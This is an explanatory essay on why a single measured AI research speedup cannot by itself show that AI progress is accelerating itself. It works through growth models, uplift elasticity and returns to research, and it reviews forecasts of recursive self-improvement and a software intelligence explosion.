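# Can a Single Measured AI Research Speedup Show That AI Progress Is Accelerating Itself?

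## What a research speedup number measures

AI companies now delegate much of the work of building new AI systems to their existing ones. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this AI R&D automation. The institute says it could create a feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more research and the research produces more capable AI, but adds that progress could also slow down. Companies and outside evaluators have begun to quantify the effect, often with statements such as "AI makes our research twice as fast".

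A single measured speedup doesn't show whether AI progress is accelerating itself, because two companies can correctly report the same speedup when one is about to slow down and the other to speed up. Suppose AI now doubles the pace of research at both companies, and at both, each further improvement takes more work than the last. At the first, the speedup levelled off at a factor of 2 a year ago and will stay there, so progress will slow as the work grows. At the second, the speedup was 1.5 a year ago and will reach 3 with the next model. Its progress will accelerate because the speedup is growing faster than the work required.

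The claim that AI progress is accelerating itself involves four quantities: the level of AI capability, the rate of progress, the change in that rate, and the feedback from capability to rate. A research speedup number compares the rate with AI's help to the rate without it under the same conditions, so it can't show by itself whether the rate is changing or whether growing capability is raising it. Similarly, a cyclist can truthfully report that her electric motor doubles her speed, compared with pedaling alone on the same stretch of road, even if a steepening hill is slowing her down. Her report also doesn't show whether the motor gains power with distance, as feedback would require.

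For AI, the level is hard to measure. A common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Software progress, the improvement in algorithms and training methods that gives more capability from the same computing power, has a more natural unit, the doubling of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. Measured this way, steady doubling is a constant rate, even though each doubling adds more than the one before, and progress accelerates when the doublings come faster.

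The speedup multiplier, m, is the rate of software progress with AI help divided by the rate the same company would reach at the same moment without it. It is already a ratio of two rates, one of them hypothetical. Write g for the actual rate and g₀ for the hypothetical one. Then g = m × g₀, and over any short period

percentage growth of g = percentage growth of m + percentage growth of g₀

Progress accelerates when the left side is positive. Measuring m on a single day gives neither term on the right. Suppose g₀ falls by a fifth over the next year at both companies because improvements are getting harder to find. The first company's multiplier stays at 2, so its progress slows by a fifth. The second company's multiplier rises from 2 to 3, so its progress speeds up by a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

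### From a faster task to faster progress

Many published figures measure something upstream of m, and the effect on m itself is usually smaller. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give several such figures from inside Anthropic and warn against taking any of them at face value. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made the code that trains a small AI model run about 52 times faster; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark say this result is no guide to the speed of real training runs. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated an output about four times what it would be without AI, and Favaro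 and Clark think the true uplift was probably somewhat lower.

The first step is to convert a speedup on tasks into a speedup for a person. Researchers also read, plan, wait for results and talk to colleagues, and the work that AI does not speed up limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as engineers across the company pushed more code. Someone who spends half the week on code and writes it eight times faster finishes the same work in 56% of the time, a speedup of about 1.8. The speedup is larger if extra code can partly replace other work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used a model that assumes this to convert the eightfold figure into an uplift of about 2.8.

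This step gives researcher uplift, u, which is how many times more research work each person gets done with AI. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes rival readings of this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The first, which is what u means below, is how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be as well off without AI as it is with it. The second is how many more employees would make up for the loss of AI. Greenblatt thinks increasing staff by a given factor is worth much less than increasing pure speed by the same factor. The third is how much longer last week's actual work would have taken by hand, which tends to overstate AI's benefit because people use it for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt's low-confidence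 guess for Anthropic, on the first reading, was 1.55, far below the 4 from the staff poll.

The next step runs from people to software progress. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power, which AI help does not increase by itself. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa quotes, is

speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the factor by which researchers work faster and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. A comparison with and without AI at the same date leaves compute unchanged, which makes its factor 1 and reduces the rule to m = u^0.55. Doubling the pace of software progress then takes an uplift of about 3.5, and Kwa's uplift of 2.8 yields only 1.77.

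The rule is a judgement about how research works, and its exponents don't come from experiments. Redwood Research treats labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Doubling software progress would take an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, but an uplift of 10 if it is 0.3. The rule also describes the pace at one instant and doesn't account for later improvements getting harder. Greenblatt would apply it only to increases of less than about thirtyfold.

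The last step is to go from software progress to AI progress as a whole. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Effective compute is that computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doublings in each add together. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. AI help speeds up only the algorithmic part. An uplift of 4 therefore makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast but overall progress only 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3, compared with 3.5 for software progress alone.

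Other forecasters convert differently. Greenblatt reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring an uplift of about 8 for the same overall doubling. Anthropic has put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if the observed uplift is the poll's 4. Greenblatt finds that requirement very hard to believe. The stage at which a company takes its measurement matters a good deal because, with Greenblatt's constants, researchers who are twice as productive make software progress 1.5 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast.

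### The same date or two dates

All of these conversions compare a world with AI help to a world without it at the same date. A pace ratio instead divides today's rate of progress by the rate in an earlier period. It is easier to measure because it doesn't require estimating how fast progress would be without AI help, but it includes the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. For example, Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. That is a pace ratio of about 1.75, whether the cause was AI help, more researchers or more chips.

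Changes in the growth of computing power alone can make the two figures differ. The table shows four situations a hypothetical company could be in today. Its effective compute used to double three times a year without help from AI, twice through better software and once through larger training runs.

| Present situation | Software doublings per year | Training compute doublings per year | Total | Speedup multiplier | Pace ratio |
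|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles software progress; compute growth unchanged | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| AI doubles software progress; compute growth stops | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| AI doubles software progress; compute growth doubles | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| No AI help; compute growth quadruples | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

With the same multiplier, the pace ratio ranges from 1.33 to 2, depending on how many chips the company can buy. The ratio is also 2 in the last row, where AI has contributed nothing.

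Computing power also affects the pace ratio through experiments. Kwa considers a case where a company's compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. The uplift doubles the pace of research and the extra compute multiplies it by another 2.55 (8^0.45), so research runs 5.1 times faster. The speedup multiplier is still 2, so a company that has promised to act once AI doubles its pace of progress would only just have reached its threshold.

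Harder problems, by contrast, slow progress. If each improvement came to need twice the research effort and nothing else changed, a company with a multiplier of 2 would move at its old pace. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries. It argues that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if the work done grows faster than the work required. Kwa's factor of 5.1 does not account for rising difficulty, so an observer in that case would probably record a lower pace ratio.

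Writers on AI often use the same word for both figures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. This is a pace ratio, but Mowshowitz also calls it a "2x speedup".

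### Rival meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The "RSI" in that title stands for recursive self-improvement, which has at least as many meanings as "speedup". The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary since Good and finds that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used two definitions: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound.

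A METR note by two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorts current uses of "recursive self-improvement" by how strong the feedback has to be. Some writers, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any effect of better models on model development. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark require full autonomy, as does AISI. *From Grind to Grasp* instead requires each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make further improvements more efficiently. Recursive self-improvement has been under way for years if any effect counts, but has not begun if full autonomy is required.

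Cunningham and colleagues don't use the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration" and give an exact test for it. In the test, software efficiency rises by 1% while the non-AI inputs, human researchers and computing power, stay fixed. The rise changes how much new efficiency research adds each month, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder and because better software makes AI more capable, which helps the research. If the two effects together raise the monthly addition by less than 1%, the growth rate falls as the technology improves and progress fizzles out. If they raise it by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if they raise it by more than 1%, growth accelerates with no further outside push.

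Suppose past discoveries contribute 0.3 of a percentage point and the AI channel 0.5. AI accounts for most of the feedback, but the sum is 0.8, which is less than 1, so progress slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips. Full automation, the stage at which AI does all the research work, does not guarantee the explosion Good had in mind, because steeply diminishing returns can still keep the sum below 1.

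From here on, "feedback" means any effect of better AI on the pace of AI research, however weak. "Acceleration" means an increase in the rate of progress over time, whatever the cause. "Self-acceleration" means acceleration that continues because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. "Recursive self-improvement" appears only where an author uses it, and it keeps that author's meaning.

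## The view that one measurement cannot show acceleration

Someone can accept a measurement showing that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research and still not know whether that pace will rise, hold or fall next year. People who hold this view also accept that better AI helps people build better AI, since such feedback is common in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips.

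But feedback leads to acceleration only if it is strong enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that each doubling of the inputs must take less time than the last, even though it is twice as large. Human population growth met this requirement for a long time, because more people could farm and also invent better ways of farming. The doubling that began in the year 0 took about 1,100 years, and the one that began in 1960 took about 40.

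*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" and "fizzle" for two possible outcomes once AI has largely automated its own research. In a foom, a 10% improvement in AI software raises the later output of AI-run research by more than 10%, and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, the same improvement raises output by less than 10%, and progress slows.

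Whether AI progress leads to foom or fizzle depends on how much the next improvement in AI further speeds up research. A speedup multiplier measures how much AI speeds up research now, after all the improvements so far, so a company on either path could report a multiplier of 2 at some point.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this problem, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Written with separate terms for AI help and for everything else, it is

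g = c × (u × H)^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency, and g is the growth rate of A, which is the pace of software progress. H is an index that combines the non-AI inputs, human researchers and computing power. Researcher uplift, u, multiplies H, so an uplift of 2 has the same effect as doubling H. The constant c only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra research work raises the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the work makes progress 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this less-than-proportional gain the stepping-on-toes effect, because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If H and A are the same on both sides of the comparison, the speedup multiplier is m = u^λ, so with λ at 0.6 a multiplier of 2 takes an uplift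 (u) of about 3.2. Greenblatt's rule of thumb has the same form, with an exponent of 0.55.

The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient is twice as hard to improve by a further 1%, so the same amount of research improves it half as fast. A company that never added researchers, chips or AI help would therefore keep improving its software, but by a smaller percentage each year.

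The ratio of the two exponents is the returns to research, r = λ/β. When progress is steady, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Epoch AI shows that under full automation, with a fixed stock of computing power, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. When people still do part of the work, whether progress accelerates also depends on how much more useful AI becomes as its software improves.

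That last quantity is the uplift elasticity, ε (epsilon), the percentage rise in uplift for each 1% improvement in AI software. An elasticity of 0 means better software makes researchers no more productive than they already are with current AI. An elasticity of 1 means a 1% improvement in software raises uplift by 1%.

### What acceleration requires

The pace is a product of powers, so its percentage growth is a sum:

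growth of g = λ × growth of u + λ × growth of H − β × g

The last term contains g because A itself grows at rate g. Cunningham and colleagues give this equation with u and H merged into a single measure of research effort. The following derivation from the standard model is new and does not come from their paper or the others named here.

Before AI was useful, u stayed at 1. Suppose the pace of progress was then steady, and let g₀ now stand for that earlier pace. A steady pace means that the growth of H exactly made up for the growing difficulty of research, so

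λ × growth of H = β × g₀

Suppose also that H keeps growing at its old rate after AI begins to help. Uplift grows at ε × g, by the definition of ε. Putting both into the sum gives

growth of g = λεg + βg₀ − βg

On the day of the measurement the company runs at m times its old pace, so g = m × g₀. Replacing λ with r × β then gives the result:

d(ln g)/dt = βg₀ × [1 + m(εr − 1)]

The left side is the growth rate of the pace. Three effects compete inside the square brackets. The 1 is the push from the company's growing staff and computing power. The company also uses up easy ideas m times as fast as it used to, which contributes −m. AI that keeps getting more useful contributes mεr. Progress accelerates when the sum is positive, which happens when

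εr > 1 − 1/m

A speedup measurement gives only m. The returns to research and the uplift elasticity require other evidence, which is harder to find for the elasticity. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on its strength, because studies of AI uplift don't report how much more capable the models became.

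If the company stops adding people and chips, the 1 disappears from the brackets and the condition becomes εr > 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same test for self-sustaining acceleration, written in different symbols. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a matching threshold for AI that becomes cheaper to run. With human labour and computing power fixed, the extra AI work from each software improvement has to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one.

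Progress that meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one accelerates only because the company keeps adding inputs from outside. If ε and r stay constant and εr is below 1, the pace levels off at g₀/(1 − εr).

The derivation makes two simplifications that can make the condition for acceleration too strict. First, it treats the speedup as new, so that without AI the company would still run at its old pace. A company that has had AI help for some time has already used up ideas it would otherwise still have, so its present pace is less than m times the old one. For such a company, the m in the condition should be the ratio of the present pace of software progress to the old pace, which lowers the bar. Second, the derivation counts only software as a source of better AI. If larger training runs also make AI more useful, uplift grows faster than ε × g and acceleration becomes easier.

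### Three futures after the same measurement

Suppose a company measures a multiplier of 2, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The returns to research are then 1.2, which Davidson and colleagues cite as a central estimate within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Before AI, the company's software efficiency tripled every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. To sustain this, its non-AI inputs had to grow about 2.5-fold a year. This is realistic, since staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

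With m = 2, the condition is εr > 0.5, and dividing by 1.2 gives a break-even elasticity of about 0.42. The table shows the company over a year at three elasticities, with all paces given as multiples of the pace before AI.

| Uplift elasticity | Pace at measurement | Pace a year later | Multiplier a year later | Eventual pace if ε stays constant | Pace a year later if non-AI inputs stop growing |
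|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.42 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.27 | 7.8 | 25 | 1.92 |

At an elasticity of 0, AI permanently makes the company's research twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the company still loses most of the gain in pace. A year after the measurement, it has used up ideas faster than its staff and computing power have grown, so its pace without AI would be only about 0.7 times the old one. Its actual pace is twice that, or about 1.4 times the old pace, and gradually falls back toward the old pace, though the company stays permanently further ahead than it would have been without the boost.

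At 0.42, the pace stays constant, but only if AI becomes helpful enough to raise the multiplier from 2 to about 3.5 within the year to make up for the harder problems. Someone who saw only the multiplier might expect a lot of acceleration, even though there is none.

At an elasticity of 0.8, the pace rises by about 64% in the first year, but this is not yet self-acceleration because εr is 0.96, which is below 1. If the company stopped adding researchers and chips on the day of the measurement, its pace would fall from 2 to 1.92 over the year. To keep accelerating without adding more, it would need an elasticity above 0.83. The eventual pace of 25 is only what the equation gives if nothing changes. Uplift reaches about 31 after one year, which is roughly where Greenblatt stops trusting his rule for converting uplift into speed.

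How quickly the futures separate also depends on β and the old pace. Chan and colleagues use a β of about 1 when they model full automation. With that value and the same r, the pace would initially change about twice as fast, but the break-even elasticity would stay at 0.42. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers have historically tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in AI. The exact paces in the table are therefore less reliable than the finding that one multiplier fits all three rows.

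### How the same uplift can hide different elasticities

Ordinary differences in how companies use AI can produce elasticities as far apart as these three. At one company, AI speeds up 75% of the research work about 11.5 times, and people do the other 25% at their old speed. At another, AI speeds up 90% of the work about 4.2 times. By Amdahl's law, both companies have an uplift of about 3.2, and with λ = 0.6 both correctly report a multiplier of 2.

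Now suppose AI software improves by 10%, and AI does its existing tasks 10% faster but takes on no new ones. Uplift rises by about 2% at the company where people still do a quarter of the work, and by nearly 7% at the one where they do a tenth. The elasticities are roughly 0.2 and 0.7, on opposite sides of the break-even value of 0.42, so progress is slowing at the first company and accelerating at the second. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know which tasks AI does as well as the total effect.

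New models can also take over work that people used to do, which would raise the elasticity at both companies. Tadepalli builds his model around the difference between doing the same tasks more cheaply and doing more kinds of tasks. If AI gets cheaper but hardly takes on new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually slow progress. If AI takes on new tasks without getting cheaper, the company spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more work, and progress also slows in the long run. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to get cheaper and to take on new tasks fast enough.

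The elasticity can also change as research progresses. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model development until that part can't be improved further. For instance, if the low-level code that runs calculations on chips already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. During such a spurt, the elasticity could be well above the threshold for self-acceleration, but it would later fall below it. Tadepalli therefore defines an intelligence explosion as a growth rate that keeps rising as AI advances without limit, which excludes a temporary rise.

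The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that AI systems improve in steps, and that many of these feedback loops may take months or years to complete. Between one model and the next, researchers may get no new help from AI while the problems keep getting harder. In the example above, four months without an increase in uplift would cut the pace by about 14%, even if the next model more than made up for it. A company that measured the trend over those four months would conclude that progress was slowing.

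Forecasts that start from a single figure therefore need an assumption about what happens next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic that superintelligence could arrive within a year "if acceleration compounds". In the model, compounding means that each improvement raises uplift by enough to produce the next. A doubled pace is equally compatible with compounding and with the first row of the table.

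### Why a larger speedup raises the bar

The condition for self-acceleration becomes stricter as the multiplier m grows, so a company that reports a multiplier of 5 is not necessarily closer to meeting it than one that reports 2. With r = 1.2, the break-even elasticity is 0.42 at a multiplier of 2 and 0.67 at a multiplier of 5. For very large multipliers it approaches 0.83, the value required when the non-AI inputs are frozen.

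The outside inputs don't speed up along with the research. At five times the old pace, a company uses up easy ideas five times as fast, but its staff and computing power still grow at the rate that was just enough to sustain the old pace. That growth used to offset all of the rising difficulty and now offsets a fifth of it. To sustain the new pace, AI has to keep getting more useful to offset the rest.

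If both companies have an elasticity of 0.5, the one that starts at twice its old pace accelerates, and the one that starts at five times its old pace slows down. With everything else the same, both head toward 2.5 times the old pace, since 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The company with the larger speedup still progresses faster in the short run and stays ahead. But the size of a company's speedup doesn't show whether its pace is rising or falling.

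In practice, a larger multiplier might well go with a higher elasticity, because the qualities that make AI very useful today could make its successors even more useful. A large speedup would then be a reason to expect acceleration. But this link between multiplier and elasticity is a claim about how AI systems develop, and it needs its own evidence.

The elasticity needed for acceleration is also lower when the speedup is small, as in the early years of AI help. When m is 1, the right side of the condition is 0, and any positive elasticity makes progress accelerate for a while, provided that the non-AI inputs keep growing as before. Even a weak feedback loop therefore produces some early acceleration, so early acceleration is weak evidence of a loop that could sustain itself.

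### The hidden second measurement

A good objection to this view is that a single measurement already shows a trend. Researcher uplift was about 1 before useful AI existed, and we don't need a study to know that. A company that measures an uplift of 3.2 today therefore has two points, one measured and one implied, and uplift rose between them.

The objection is right that the present level carries information about the past. An uplift of 3.2 shows that better software has at some point made AI more useful to researchers. But calculating an elasticity also requires knowing how much the software improved while the uplift rose to that level. If the software went through four doublings between when AI gave no help and when the uplift was measured, the average elasticity over that period is 0.42, which happens to equal the break-even value in the worked example.

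But whether progress accelerates depends on the current elasticity, and the same average is compatible with very different current values. If uplift rose to 3.2 during the first two doublings and has stayed there since, the current elasticity is 0, and the company is returning to its old pace. If AI gave no help during the first two doublings and uplift then rose to 3.2 during the last two, the current elasticity is 0.83, just enough to hold the pace without any growth in staff or chips. Both histories have the same starting point and the same present measurement.

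Cunningham and colleagues do this kind of calculation with real figures. They estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, the average gain was about 9% per point, well below 15%. The 4 comes from Anthropic's staff poll and is probably too high.

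The same endpoints allow a different conclusion about the present. If the first 8 of the 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole gain, each of those last 8 would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but they think the gain per point is probably rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So they treat their result as a description of the period since coding agents appeared, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

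The objection is stronger when the period is short. If AI gave no measurable help until a few months before the measurement, the current slope can't differ much from the average, and a high uplift would be strong evidence of a steep recent rise. If the period was a year or more and companies adopted several generations of models during it, the current slope can easily differ from the average.

An average growth rate can hide when the growth happened, as Anthropic's code output shows. The amount of code each engineer merged was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. A straight line from 2021 to the eightfold figure of mid-2026 would show growth in years that had none and understate the growth in 2026. The changes in growth rate are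 informative even though the eightfold figure exaggerates the gain in productivity.

A slope can also flatten. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI tools changed the value of their work. The respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The factor therefore grew 54% in the first year and was expected to grow 25% in the second. These figures are self-reports and a forecast, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size. But if the respondents are right that growth will slow, extrapolating the first year's growth rate would give about 3.1 for March 2027, which is too high. The elasticity would have fallen by nearly half if AI software improved as much in the second year as in the first, and by more if the software improved faster.

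## The view that one measurement is enough once returns to research are known

At full automation, AI would do all the research, so software that could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would double the research workforce. The uplift elasticity, which is the hardest quantity to observe today, would therefore be 1, and nobody would have to measure it. A company that knew its returns to research, r, and its current speedup could then work out how its pace would change without measuring the speedup again.

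Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the reasoning behind this view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A "software intelligence explosion" is Forethought's term for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, with the amount of hardware fixed.

### How full automation removes an unknown

When the non-AI inputs stop growing, progress accelerates if εr is greater than 1. If ε is 1, the condition becomes r > 1, which doesn't contain the speedup multiplier. Whether the pace rises or falls then depends only on r, the returns to research. The speedup just shows how fast the company is progressing at the start.

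Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The next two doublings then take 6 and 18 papers, which the growing workforce writes in 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, the third takes even less time, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months.

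At the two-month mark, an observer would find the same doubled output in both cases. The cases differ in how much research the next doubling requires. This is what r measures, and r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The view also depends on knowing r before full automation. Eth and Davidson argue that r describes how software responds to research effort, whoever supplies it, so researchers can estimate it from the work people do now. They compare how fast the research workforce has grown with how fast software has improved. Whether such estimates are good enough is a separate dispute. The estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of 1, and Chan and colleagues say only that an explosion is possible, based on preliminary evidence.

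The elasticity ε equals 1 partly because of the choice of units. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. But better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, which counting copies doesn't capture. Eth and Davidson treat a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises total research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition keeps ε at 1, but researchers still have to find out how many of these doublings a technical improvement is worth.

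In a follow-up paper, Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. This conversion alone doubles Forethought's estimate of r. The estimate therefore still depends on how much improvements in AI help research, but this now affects r instead of ε.

### The Forethought simulation

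That follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), turns the argument into a forecast. Its simulation starts on the day a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. From then on, computing power stays constant and research labour grows at the same rate as software improves.

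The first input is the initial speedup, which is how many times faster software improves just after deployment than it did from 2020 to 2024. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Strictly speaking, the initial speedup is a pace ratio, but in the simulation AI causes the whole increase, so it serves as the speedup multiplier here.

An eightfold speedup may seem small for 900 times as much labour. In a simple economic model that is one of Forethought's guides, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. Having them also think 30 times as fast avoids further duplication and multiplies the speed of progress by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought's median estimate is eight rather than 15 partly because less capable AI systems will already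 have found some of the easy improvements.

The second input is r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. A third, p, is the exponent that determines how much extra labour raises the pace when computing power is fixed. Its median is 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. Together they give a rule for how the time software takes to double changes from one doubling to the next:

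next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is greater than 1, because the exponent is then negative, and more time if r is less than 1. Forethought assumes that software doubles every three months before deployment. This is faster than training efficiency, which doubles every nine months, because it includes gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run.

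The table applies the rule to nine cases, with p at 0.3 and r constant.

| Initial speedup | First doubling | Eleventh doubling if r = 0.6 | Eleventh doubling if r = 1.2 | Eleventh doubling if r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 183 days | 32 days | 14 days |
| 8 | 11 days | 46 days | 8 days | 3.4 days |
| 32 | 2.9 days | 11 days | 2 days | 0.8 days |

Whether progress accelerates after the initial speedup depends on r, the returns to research. If r is 0.6, a company that begins at 32 times the old pace slows down, and its doubling time grows from about 3 days to 11. A company that begins at only twice the old pace accelerates if r is 2.4, with its doubling time falling from 46 days to 14. Doubling the initial speedup would halve all of these times but wouldn't turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

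In the full simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a limit, because software can't improve forever. The fourth input is the distance to that limit. Forethought assumes that training could become between 6 and 16 factors of ten more efficient after deployment, with a median of 11. It bases this range on guesses about how much more efficiently people learn than the first fully automated AI researchers would, and how much further an ideal learner could go.

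Acceleration therefore ends long before the limit. With the median inputs, r drops from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, when training has become about 70 times as efficient. The formula gives a rise in the pace of software progress from 8 times the old pace just after deployment to a little over 10 times at that point, an increase of only about 30%. Progress then begins to slow. In this median case, the jump at deployment raises the pace far more than the feedback that follows.

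### What drives the headline probabilities

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. Progress accelerated after the initial jump in about 60% of runs. This figure follows directly from the assumed distribution for r, 58% of which lies above 1.

A second figure of about 60% is easily confused with the first. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it will compress at least ten. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the gains from growing computing power. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

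The second 60% would be almost the same if progress never accelerated. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires six years of software progress in that year. A constant sixfold pace is enough, and 60% of the assumed distribution for the initial speedup lies above 6. The table makes the same comparison for Forethought's other results. Its last column assumes the pace stays at its initial level and software doesn't reach its limit.

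| Progress compressed | Constant pace needed | Forethought's probability | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 6 times | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 20 times | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 18 times | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into 4 months | 60 times | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down or reach the limit roughly cancel out. Feedback visibly changes only the four-month figures, because some runs briefly go much faster than their starting pace. The one-year probabilities therefore mostly reflect the speedup forecast for the first day of full automation, and they give little evidence about whether that speedup will then grow.

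The source of the range for the initial speedup therefore matters. Critics of the paper complained that its formalism makes it look more rigorous than the evidence justifies, and that key inputs were guesses by five employees of AI companies. When asked directly how much such AI would speed up overall progress, the five gave factors from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Their answers about separate sources of speedup, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a mean of 14, almost three times as high.

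Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating each input from several angles. For the initial speedup, these included the economic model, the survey, and interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. He also argued that leaving out the calculation would have made the forecast worse, and harder to check because readers couldn't have entered their own numbers. He conceded that the estimate of the limit to software was especially speculative and agreed to add more warnings about it. The paper already includes a warning not to trust its exact numbers.

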